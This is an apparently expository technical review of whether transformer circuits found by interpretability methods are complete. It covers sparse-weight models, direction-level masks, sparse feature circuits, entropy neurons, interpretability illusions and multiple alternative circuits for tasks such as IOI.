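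They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. The search trains a mask on each node. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream. The search minimises the number of nodes while keeping the task loss at 0.15 or lower, equivalent to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. Deleted nodes take their mean value over the training text. The search doesn't test weights separately, so the circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

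The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same overall loss on Python code. For quotation marks, the whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the opening mark.
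3. The head uses the other neuron's signal as its value, copies it to the end of the string, and so selects the matching mark.

The circuits pass both the faithfulness and removal tests. Each circuit reaches the target loss with everything else ablated, and ablating only the circuit severely damages performance.

One of the circuits is a reasonable simplification, but it still omits a redundant path that the model uses. The circuit counts open brackets to determine whether to close one list or two. In the full model, attention heads in layers 2 and 3 both write this count to the same channel of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues deleted layer 3's contribution by hand and increased layer 2's to compensate, having checked that replacing layer 3's signal with a multiple of layer 2's did little harm to the model in general.

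The circuit still led to a correct prediction about the full model. Layer 2 averages the bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model fail to detect the nesting. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence that the circuit reflects a real mechanism than its size or its score on the original task.

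Gao and colleagues also argue that their replacement values make the circuits more complete. In another task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so if ablated nodes take their values from the paired prompt, the name stays available and the search can drop the part of the circuit that copies it. Gao and colleagues instead use a mean over ordinary code, which removes the name, so the search has to keep that part.

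A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think this approach is unlikely to ever produce a frontier model. They have also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps between the two, and used the sparse circuits to change the dense models' outputs, so far on two simple tasks.

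### What the pruned circuits left out

Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, which also looked easy to interpret. But several of these circuits worked differently from the models they were taken from.

In one task, the model continues a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she". In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token back to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so it left out the step of finding the name, and the same head gave equal attention to every token. The circuit still got the answer right because the remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

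Drori then changed the task to one the model had no reason to learn, in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" had to follow female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the larger size is some evidence that the model had not learned the altered task, but a researcher who saw only the 30-node circuit might have believed it had.

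The clearest test used a simplified form of IOI in which the answer is "him" or "her", whichever matches the first of two names. In the search prompts, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by detecting the gender of the second name and predicting the opposite pronoun. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender. The full model gave it an average probability of 81%, so it must have a better mechanism that the circuits omitted.

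The search caused these failures, so they don't show that sparse training is a bad idea. Drori also replaced deleted nodes with zeros instead of their mean activations, which usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that means might have been more faithful. Part of the problem came from the final layer norm. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the layer norm enlarges whatever remains, and a few weak signals can then determine the answer. Keeping the norm's scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also made them better at handling names of the same gender in one model but worse in another.

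### One weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the weight may have other uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could cover a weight's use across all the text a model handles. They removed one MLP weight at a time and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to identify those tokens by checking conditions such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

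To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ was true. Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the intact model's loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ holds. The function's recovery is

$$1-\frac{\text{CE}_f-\text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing-\text{CE}_0} .$$

For a function to be good, restoring the weight at the tokens where the function is true must recover at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it at all other tokens must recover no more than 25%. The function also can't be true at more than half of the tokens, which rules out descriptions that cover nearly everything.

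On new text, 20–30% of the high-impact weights had such a description in two sparse models (one from Gao and colleagues, the other from Drori), compared with 0–3% in two dense models. Under the strictest test, the shares among all nonzero weights were 15% and 9.6% in the sparse models and 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense ones.

Descriptions of individual weights can separate functions that a search over neurons would combine. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two and three digits. But a description only predicts when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most high-impact weights in the sparse models had no adequate description, although the test only allows short rules about nearby tokens, so it would miss a weight whose effect depends on a whole paragraph.

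### Parts that must be removable in any combination

Parameter decomposition tries to find better units inside an ordinary dense model. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, split each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple matrices and a small remainder:

$$W=\Delta+\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} .$$

Each part $u_c v_c^{\top}$ measures how far the input points along one direction, $v_c$, and writes that amount along another, $u_c$. A separate network estimates how important each part is at each token, from $g_c=0$ (not needed) to $g_c=1$ (essential). The goal of training is to make as few parts as possible important on any given input.

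The method is relevant to completeness because of how it tests the unimportant parts. Most circuit searches ablate everything outside the circuit at once. Braun and colleagues instead multiply each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and require the output to stay almost the same for every choice of these numbers. The model therefore has to work whether an unimportant part is present, absent or partly present, whatever happens to the other unimportant parts. Testing every combination is infeasible, so training uses random ones along with an adversary that searches for the combination that changes the output most.

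This detects parts that cancel each other out, which even the full knockout definition misses. In the earlier example, where the output is $a+p-q$, removing only $p$ or only $q$ changes the output, so both count as important under the stricter requirement.

The decomposition doesn't solve the problem of redundant paths. If the output is $\min(1,a+b)$ and $a$ is marked as important, the output stays at 1 whether $b$ is present or not. The decomposition can therefore mark $b$ as unimportant and still meet the requirement, and the pressure to use few parts favors this. A complete account of this model would need a further step, such as removing $a$ and checking which part then produces the output.

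A commenter on Drori's post recommends the same kind of test for pruned circuits, arguing that when a search removes many nodes completely, it can select nodes whose effects cancel in just the way needed to give the right answer. Removing random or adversarially chosen subsets makes this much harder.

Braun and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one token. When they started with up to four times as many parts, the number in use stayed about the same. This suggests that, unlike in a search over heads or neurons, the size of the units depends more on the model than on the researcher's settings.

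Many of the parts in attention layers also span several heads. Most of those that form queries and keys have weights in all six heads of their layer, and Braun and colleagues describe several behaviours, such as attending to the previous token, that the heads carry out jointly. For behaviours like these, a head is both too large and too small a unit to search over, because it contains pieces of several computations that also extend over other heads.

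The decomposition doesn't yet meet its own requirement. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to look for a damaging combination, 3.8 with 80 steps, and 25 with 160, at which point the output no longer resembled the original model's. Some of this divergence may be harmless, since Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every possible attack. But even with no adversary, keeping only the parts marked as important gave predictions no better than the original model's after about 12% of its training, so those parts leave out much of what the model learned.

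### Large weights that do nothing useful

Reading the largest weights instead of searching for a circuit can fail, and Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated its virtual weights, the direct effects of one unit on another through the residual stream.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can therefore only make the prediction worse.

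Such interference weights arise because the residual stream is narrow. The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are nearly 17 million virtual weights from input tokens to output tokens. Two matrices with about 2 million entries in total produce all of these weights through a stream of just 256 numbers, so training can't set each one separately. Strengthening a useful connection also changes others, and some of those become large by accident. According to the forum post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, sparse training is a straightforward way to avoid interference weights, but it makes the models very expensive to train.

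Turner and colleagues judge a virtual weight by its effectiveness and helpfulness instead of its size. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, estimated as a KL divergence, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other signals nearly always outweigh it. When they sorted the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place. Large weights can still be helpful, as with a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights are on the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

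Removing the least effective 70% of all 331 million virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but the remaining weights did not form a small circuit. From a random sample, Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, and preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model.

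## Directions inside components that a search can miss

A behaviour can be spread thinly inside a single component as well as across a model's weights. An attention head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers at each token position, multiplies them by its output matrix, and adds the resulting 768-number vector to the residual stream. It can write along 64 independent directions, and an MLP block can write along all 768. A search over whole heads keeps or drops a head's 64 directions together, so it does not identify which ones the behaviour depends on.

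### Small directions that add up

A search inside a component often singles out one main direction. An auxiliary direction is any other direction that affects the behaviour. The term is descriptive and not standard in the field.

Suppose the main direction adds 3.0 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and fifteen auxiliary directions add 0.2 each. A search that tests one direction at a time, as ACDC does with edges, and uses a threshold of 0.25 would discard all fifteen, although together they add as much as the main one.

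Testing the finished circuit may not reveal the loss. If the two names are the only options and nothing else contributes, the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 99.8% and the circuit gives it 95.3%. The top answer is the same, and the KL divergence is only 0.04. The loss is clearer in the logit difference, which falls from 6.0 to 3.0.

Some methods use information about directions but still report whole heads. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calculates gradients for many paraphrases of a prompt and ranks GPT-2 small's heads by the subspace those gradients span. On six tasks, this worked better than ranking heads by the average size or consistency of their gradients. The result suggests that a head's importance may not lie along one fixed direction.

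### Masks on singular directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, search over directions directly. They use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

$$W=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top} .$$

Term $k$ takes the input's component along $u_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $v_k$. The $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_k$.

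Each head has two matrices to decompose. The query–key matrix determines where the head attends, and the output–value matrix determines what it writes. With bias terms included, the first has 64 directions and the second has 65. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 directions in total across all its heads and the input and output matrices of its MLP blocks.

Every direction gets a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. In the output–value and MLP matrices, the mask mixes the clean input $x$ with the corrupted input $x'$, so the matrix's output becomes

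$$\sum_k \big(m_k x+(1-m_k)x'\big)\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top} .$$

In the query–key matrices, the mask only shrinks a direction towards zero. Ahmad and colleagues argue that mixing in corrupted values there would superimpose two incompatible attention patterns. Gradient descent then trains all the masks to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathcal M})+\lambda\sum_k m_k ,$$

where $p$ is the intact model's prediction, $p_{\mathcal M}$ is the masked model's, and $\lambda$ is 0.00015.

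The experiments covered three tasks. In the gender pronoun task, the model completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and intact models make the same top prediction.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and intact | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% and 79% | 77% |
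| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | – | 33% |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% and 77% | 86% |

The IOI circuit is a small share of the model but still contains about 3,200 directions. Even with that many, the masked model apparently gives a different answer from the full model on 23% of prompts. The low exact match for Greater-Than matters less because many different years are correct.

On IOI, the masks split each of the three name mover heads into several directions. In head 9.6, one query–key direction (mask 0.97) responds to names, usually more strongly at their first mention. Another (0.64) scores names positively and verbs such as "gave" negatively, and a third (0.53) responds to the first token of the text. In head 9.9, one direction scores the second mention of a name 2.31 points lower than the first.

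Some of these descriptions are better supported than others. In head 10.0, one direction supposedly favours the indirect object, but it does so on only 54–59% of prompts, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established each direction's causal role.

The paper's strongest causal evidence comes from the gender pronoun task, which also shows why auxiliary directions matter. On masculine prompts, the experiment replaced the contributions of selected directions with their averages from feminine prompts. Changing only the masculine directions turned 8.9% of the model's "he" answers into "she", while changing all the selected gender directions turned 83.5%. A circuit with only the masculine directions would therefore miss most of this effect.

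Even the full set of directions looks incomplete. The reverse change on feminine prompts turned only 4.7% of "she" answers into "he", so something outside the set probably still favoured "she". Multiplying the singular values by five changed all of these answers, but it also made the directions far stronger than normal. The directions can therefore control the pronoun, but they may not do so alone at their normal strength.

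### What the masks leave out

The training objective again rewards only faithfulness and sparsity. Keeping a direction at full strength adds 0.00015 to the loss, so training drops the direction unless keeping it lowers the KL divergence by more than that.

Several directions with masks near zero look relevant. On 83% of Greater-Than prompts, one direction in head 6.9 gives its highest score to the year digits the answer must exceed, but its mask is 0.000007. Another direction in the same head picks out those digits on 67% of prompts, with a similar average score, and has a mask of 0.99. The first direction may duplicate a stronger one that picks out the digits on every prompt, or it may be useless to the model. Removing the stronger direction first, as CoAx does with main heads, could show which explanation is right, but the masks alone can't.

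A search can also miss a direction that is about equally active on every prompt. The strongest output–value direction in head 11.7 pushes towards "her" and "she". Its average activation is 0.755 on masculine prompts and 0.774 on feminine ones, and its mask is almost zero. Ahmad and colleagues reasonably conclude that it doesn't help the model tell the genders apart, but it still pushes towards feminine words on every prompt. Masking it has little effect because the corrupted input supplies nearly the same push, so the search leaves it out even though the circuit depends on it.

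Singular directions also may not match the model's functional parts. Suppose a head reads names along one direction and dates along a perpendicular one, then writes the two with equal strength along directions 60° apart. The SVD's output directions must be perpendicular, so it can't return these two functions. It returns one term that reads the sum of the two signals (singular value 1.22) and one that reads their difference (singular value 0.71). Both terms mix names and dates equally, so keeping only the stronger one still transmits dates and distorts the names.

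Parameter decomposition learns the directions through training to avoid fixing them in advance. Ahmad and colleagues suggest letting the singular directions shift during training for a similar reason. They also note that weaker directions, or interactions between directions, may account for some of the computation.

### Narrow channels between heads

A direction matters to a later head only if that head reads it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used this to look for connections in the weights without running the model. They started with the composition score from earlier work, which compares what one matrix $W_1$ writes with what a later matrix $W_2$ reads:

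$$\frac{\|W_1W_2\|_F}{\|W_1\|_F\,\|W_2\|_F} .$$

Here $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. For whole heads, the score was mostly noise. Heads that work together in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random heads.

Splitting the earlier head's matrix into its 64 singular components and scoring each one separately made the score much clearer. When compared with what name mover 9.9 reads, one component of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average component. Such a match is hard to see in the whole-head score because the square of that score is a weighted average of the squared component scores. If one component scores 0.5, the other 63 score 0.1, and all have equal singular values, the whole head scores only 0.12.

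To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted single components from the weights and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring component of one S-inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7–14%, though it had little effect for head 7.3. A search that tested these components separately with a 15% threshold would therefore drop all of them, even though they carry the main signal that directs the name movers' attention.

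The number of directions a model needs also depends on the prompt. When the prompt contains two names, changing the strength of a single component is enough to switch head 9.9's attention between them. Merullo and colleagues also used prompts that list several objects and then repeat all but one, which the model has to supply. On these prompts, one component could direct attention only to the first or last object, whereas three components from different heads could direct it to those in between. Setting those three components to suitable values raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. A search on IOI prompts could keep one of these directions and drop the others without much loss, even though the model can use them for longer lists.

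The method doesn't find every connection. Merullo and colleagues found no such narrow channel from previous-token heads to induction heads. They also relied on earlier work to know which heads to examine. The score for queries and keys doesn't carry over directly to models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama, because those models rotate queries and keys according to their positions before comparing them.

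### Learned features and what they fail to capture

A matrix has only as many singular directions as its rank, but a model may represent many more concepts than that. Sparse autoencoders address this by learning a large set of directions, called features, from a component's activations. Only a few features are active at a time. The autoencoder writes an activation $x$ as

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x) ,$$

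where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, and $b$ is a constant. The error term $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) search over these features and treat the error terms as extra nodes. They score each node with integrated gradients and keep those above a threshold. Including the errors makes the sum exact, so the search still has access to any information the features miss.

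"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 in Gemma. Explaining half of it with neurons took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. But the node counts make the feature circuits look smaller than they are, because one error node can contain hundreds of directions.

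Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the error nodes. Dropping the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. Dropping only the errors from attention layers and MLP blocks did less damage. So the residual-stream features leave out something the model needs for the task. The missing information could be whether the subject is singular or plural, or something more general that keeps later layers working.

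An error node shows where the unexplained computation is, but not what it does. A circuit that includes these nodes can be faithful even if nobody can interpret much of its computation. Keeping the error nodes is still better than discarding them, because the drop in performance without them roughly measures how much the features miss.

The removal test gave a better result. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error term left in place. But as with other circuits, removing one indispensable step is enough to pass this test.

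The circuits small enough to read are also far from complete. Marks and colleagues studied an 86-node circuit in Pythia and a 223-node circuit in Gemma, chosen to keep the number of features manageable, and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuits show plausible routes, such as features that detect a plural subject and then promote plural verbs, but about four-fifths of the behaviour depends on something else. The faithfulness scores also exclude the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences.

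### Directions that change the scale

Some directions affect the output without favouring any particular token. The final layer norm divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's length, and the unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits. A component can therefore lower the model's confidence by lengthening the stream in a direction that has almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix. If the divisor rises by 10%, a logit difference of 3.5 between "Mary" and "John" falls to 3.2, and "Mary" goes from 33 times as probable as "John" to 24 times. Every other logit difference shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

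*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that entropy neurons work this way. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix maps about 12 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions.

Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, once normally and once with the layer norm's scale held fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference to the change in loss for 100 random neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons. For some of these six, only a small part of the effect on loss remained. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 7B.

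Some neurons act mainly by changing the final normalization scale, and whether a circuit search finds them depends on how it measures their effects. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix and holds the scale fixed, so it would miss most of what these neurons do. Running the model with the neuron ablated includes the change of scale, but accuracy barely changes because the top token usually stays the same. KL divergence between the original and ablated outputs is more likely to reveal these neurons, if the effect is large enough to pass the search's threshold.

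Holding the scale fixed can distort the measured effects of ordinary components too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared direct logit attribution with the exact direct effect of each head in GPT-2 small. The average error was 49% of the average effect. An error that large could raise the measured effect of a direction worth 0.2 logits above a threshold of 0.25.

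Fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without layer norms reduced the error to zero, with slightly worse performance. The entropy neurons also became inactive, which confirms that they act through the layer norm. But attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, so layer norm is probably not the main source of error in gradient-based searches such as EAP.

### Patching a direction the model wasn't using

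Looking inside components can also lead a search to credit a direction with a role that it doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3=x .$$

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also holds the number but is disconnected, meaning that the output does not depend on it. The second unit is dormant. It is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

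Patching along a direction replaces only the part of an activation that lies along that direction. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2+1=5$. Patching the third unit would also give 5, but here the third unit has not changed. The disconnected first unit has different activations on the two inputs, and the patch transferred part of that difference to the dormant second unit.

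Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer in a chosen way. They searched for the signal for which name comes first, both in the MLP block of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output.

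| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, which should have made little difference if the direction normally carried the signal. Patching the whole MLP block slightly helped the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, which in that case is the part that doesn't affect the three name movers' queries. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers,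 which is strong evidence that a successful patch doesn't show that the model learned to use that direction.

Another possible reading is that the MLP block contains two active directions that carry the signal and cancel each other, and patching only one disturbs the cancellation. Both directions would then belong in a complete account, like $p$ and $q$ in the earlier example. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely as a general explanation, because their results suggest that such directions exist in almost every MLP block between two communicating components.

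Singular-value masks avoid this problem inside an MLP block. Every direction with a nonzero singular value in the block's output matrix is perpendicular to the disconnected part, so a mask can't combine the two. The masks can still mix clean and corrupted signals in ways that no real prompt would.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations will usually overlap with the disconnected part of a component, because nothing keeps the output of earlier layers out of it. A test that penalises this overlap can therefore reject a correct direction.

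The paper's example is the third unit of the toy network, the unit that carries the number. Removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of its effect, so it fails the test. But the 20% figure depends on patching with a vector shorter than length 1. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, because the two have the same connected part in this network. The test therefore can't distinguish them here, which supports the broader point that it isn't decisive alone.

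Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the fall in logit difference. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that lowering a name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the logit difference without changing the answer. This is true, but the starting difference on IOI is about 3.5, so the patch's 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues argue that three such contributions together would change the answer. Logit difference is more useful for judging completeness, because a search that counts only changed answers would miss most auxiliary directions.

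The criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues note that a direction trained and tested on one pair may have learned only to produce that one answer.

For a circuit search, checking the direction matters more than settling the dispute over the name. A researcher can remove its disconnected part, patch the whole component, and compare how much the connected and disconnected parts vary between prompts. It also helps if the direction wasn't found by training on the output. Merullo and colleagues found their inhibition channels in the weights, and patching them lowered the logit difference by 97.5% and changed 35% of answers, which is good evidence that the model uses those channels.

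Wu and colleagues also found signs that no single head contains the whole name-order signal. Directions trained on each layer 8 head separately changed no answers. A direction across the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 changed fewer than 20%, while one in the layer's combined attention output changed about 48%. A search that examines each head separately could therefore miss a direction that spans several of them. A head that scores 0% may still contribute, though, by shifting the logits too little to change the answer.

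## Several circuits for one behaviour

Asking whether a circuit is complete assumes there is one right set of parts to find. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each do the task, Wang and colleagues' knockout definition requires a complete circuit to include both. But if searches can return dozens of circuits with little in common, a circuit that includes them all could contain much of the model. It therefore matters whether these circuits are different mechanisms or each capture part of the same one.

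### Penalising overlap

Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They ran DiscoGP once, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges. If $R$ is the set of edges already used, $N$ the number of edges in the model, and $p_e$ a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the search favours keeping edge $e$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e\in R}p_e .$$

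On IOI, this produced circuit A, with 1,158 edges, and circuit B, with 1,289. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Each circuit picks the right name on every prompt when zeros replace the rest of the model. Removing either one from the full model lowers accuracy to about 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The overlap is small, but it is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as close to chance. Without the penalty, two circuits from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. With the penalty, pairs of circuits on eight other tasks overlapped by 5–11% and had accuracies above 91%.

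Across 20 runs on IOI, 11 edges appeared in every circuit and 7,382 appeared in at least one. If each run had chosen its edges at random, we would expect no edge to appear in all 20 circuits and about 14,000 to appear in at least one. The searches therefore reuse edges much more often than they would by chance, even though they are penalised for it.

Other methods also gave different circuits from run to run. The ACDC runs differed only in the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer.

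| Search on IOI | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, values from other prompts | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, matching all predictions | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning, matching the answer only | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| DiscoGP, random starts | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| DiscoGP, overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |

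How much the circuits differ between runs depends on the ablation method and the objective. About half of an average ACDC circuit recurs in every run when ablated edges are given values from other prompts, but only 14% does when they are set to zero. For Edge Pruning, the share is 45% when the circuit has to match the model's predictions for every token and 11% when it only has to get the name right. Part of the variation therefore comes from lenient objectives that many circuits can satisfy.

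### A circuit of three edges

The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits are alone enough to solve more than 90% of IOI prompts. Chen and colleagues searched among these edges and found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. Its edges form a single chain from the embeddings to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the score of "Mary". The chain probably works by counting names. The head's query and key inputs are zeros, so it attends to all tokens equally and lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit gets the answer from a head that lowers that answer's score in the intact model.

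Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%, and removing all three gives almost the same result. Removing one edge should already disable the chain, so the drop after the second removal must come from what these edges do outside it.

The three edges are hard to replace as a group. Removing them from the circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and DiscoGP could not find a circuit above 80% when it had to avoid all three. It succeeded only after Chen and colleagues split IOI into two tasks, one for prompts that introduce "Mary" first and one for those that introduce "John" first. The researchers take this as evidence that no component is essential.

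However, the split makes the task easier. If the answer is always the first name, a circuit can copy that name without detecting which name occurs twice. Any small circuit that handles both orders may still require the three edges when zeros replace everything outside it.

### Why removing one circuit disables the other

Removing circuit A leaves 31,333 edges in the model, including 1,193 (93%) of circuit B's 1,289. The model then fails at the task, which is puzzling because B can do the task alone.

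The 96 shared edges probably explain most of this. A and B come from different runs than the 20 circuits above, but they very likely contain the same three-edge chain. Removing those three edges alone brings the full model down to 31%, and removing A would also remove them from B.

DiscoGP's completeness term encourages this kind of sharing, because a circuit can satisfy the term by including an edge that every route depends on. The overlap penalty does little to prevent such sharing, since reusing one edge adds at most 1/32,491 to the penalty before weighting.

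Zero ablation is a second likely cause. DiscoGP selected B to work with every other edge set to zero. After A is removed, what remains of B runs alongside about 30,000 edges that were set to zero in that test, so its components receive inputs that occur neither in the intact model nor when B runs alone. Geng and colleagues' context distortion applies here, since a circuit that works under one set of replaced signals may fail under another.

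Zero ablation often disrupts a model generally, which may also account for part of the drop to 46%. Removing 1,158 random edges in the same way would show how much.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike the dormant backups behind self-repair. But a circuit's success with the rest of the model set to zero doesn't show that it works the same way in the full model. The three-edge chain gives good reason to doubt it, because head 10.7 normally attends selectively to the names and pushes against the correct answer.

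### The superposition argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. Suppose five edges add 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 to the right answer's logit, and the task needs a total of 1. The first edge alone, the second and third together, and the fourth and fifth together each reach that total, which gives three circuits with no edges in common.

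The proof generalises this by counting. Choose $s$ of $E$ units, let $B$ be the most that any unit can change a measured logit, and let $D$ be the number of prompts times the number of logits measured on each. Divide the possible results into cells of width $\delta$. If

$$\binom{E}{s}>\Big(\Big\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\Big\rceil+1\Big)^{D},$$

there are more circuits than cells, so at least two circuits must give results within $\delta$ of each other. A stricter version of the condition guarantees that two such circuits have little overlap. If the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, small differences in the logits don't change that answer. Chen and colleagues attribute the collisions to superposition, in which many contributions share the same limited space.

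The guarantee is weak for GPT-2 small. The proof counts each attention head and MLP block as one unit, so $E$ is 156. Even if no unit can change a logit by more than the tolerance $\delta$, the inequality holds only up to about 20 measured values, such as one logit difference on each of 20 prompts. The proof also establishes only that two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, and assumes that they agree with the full model.

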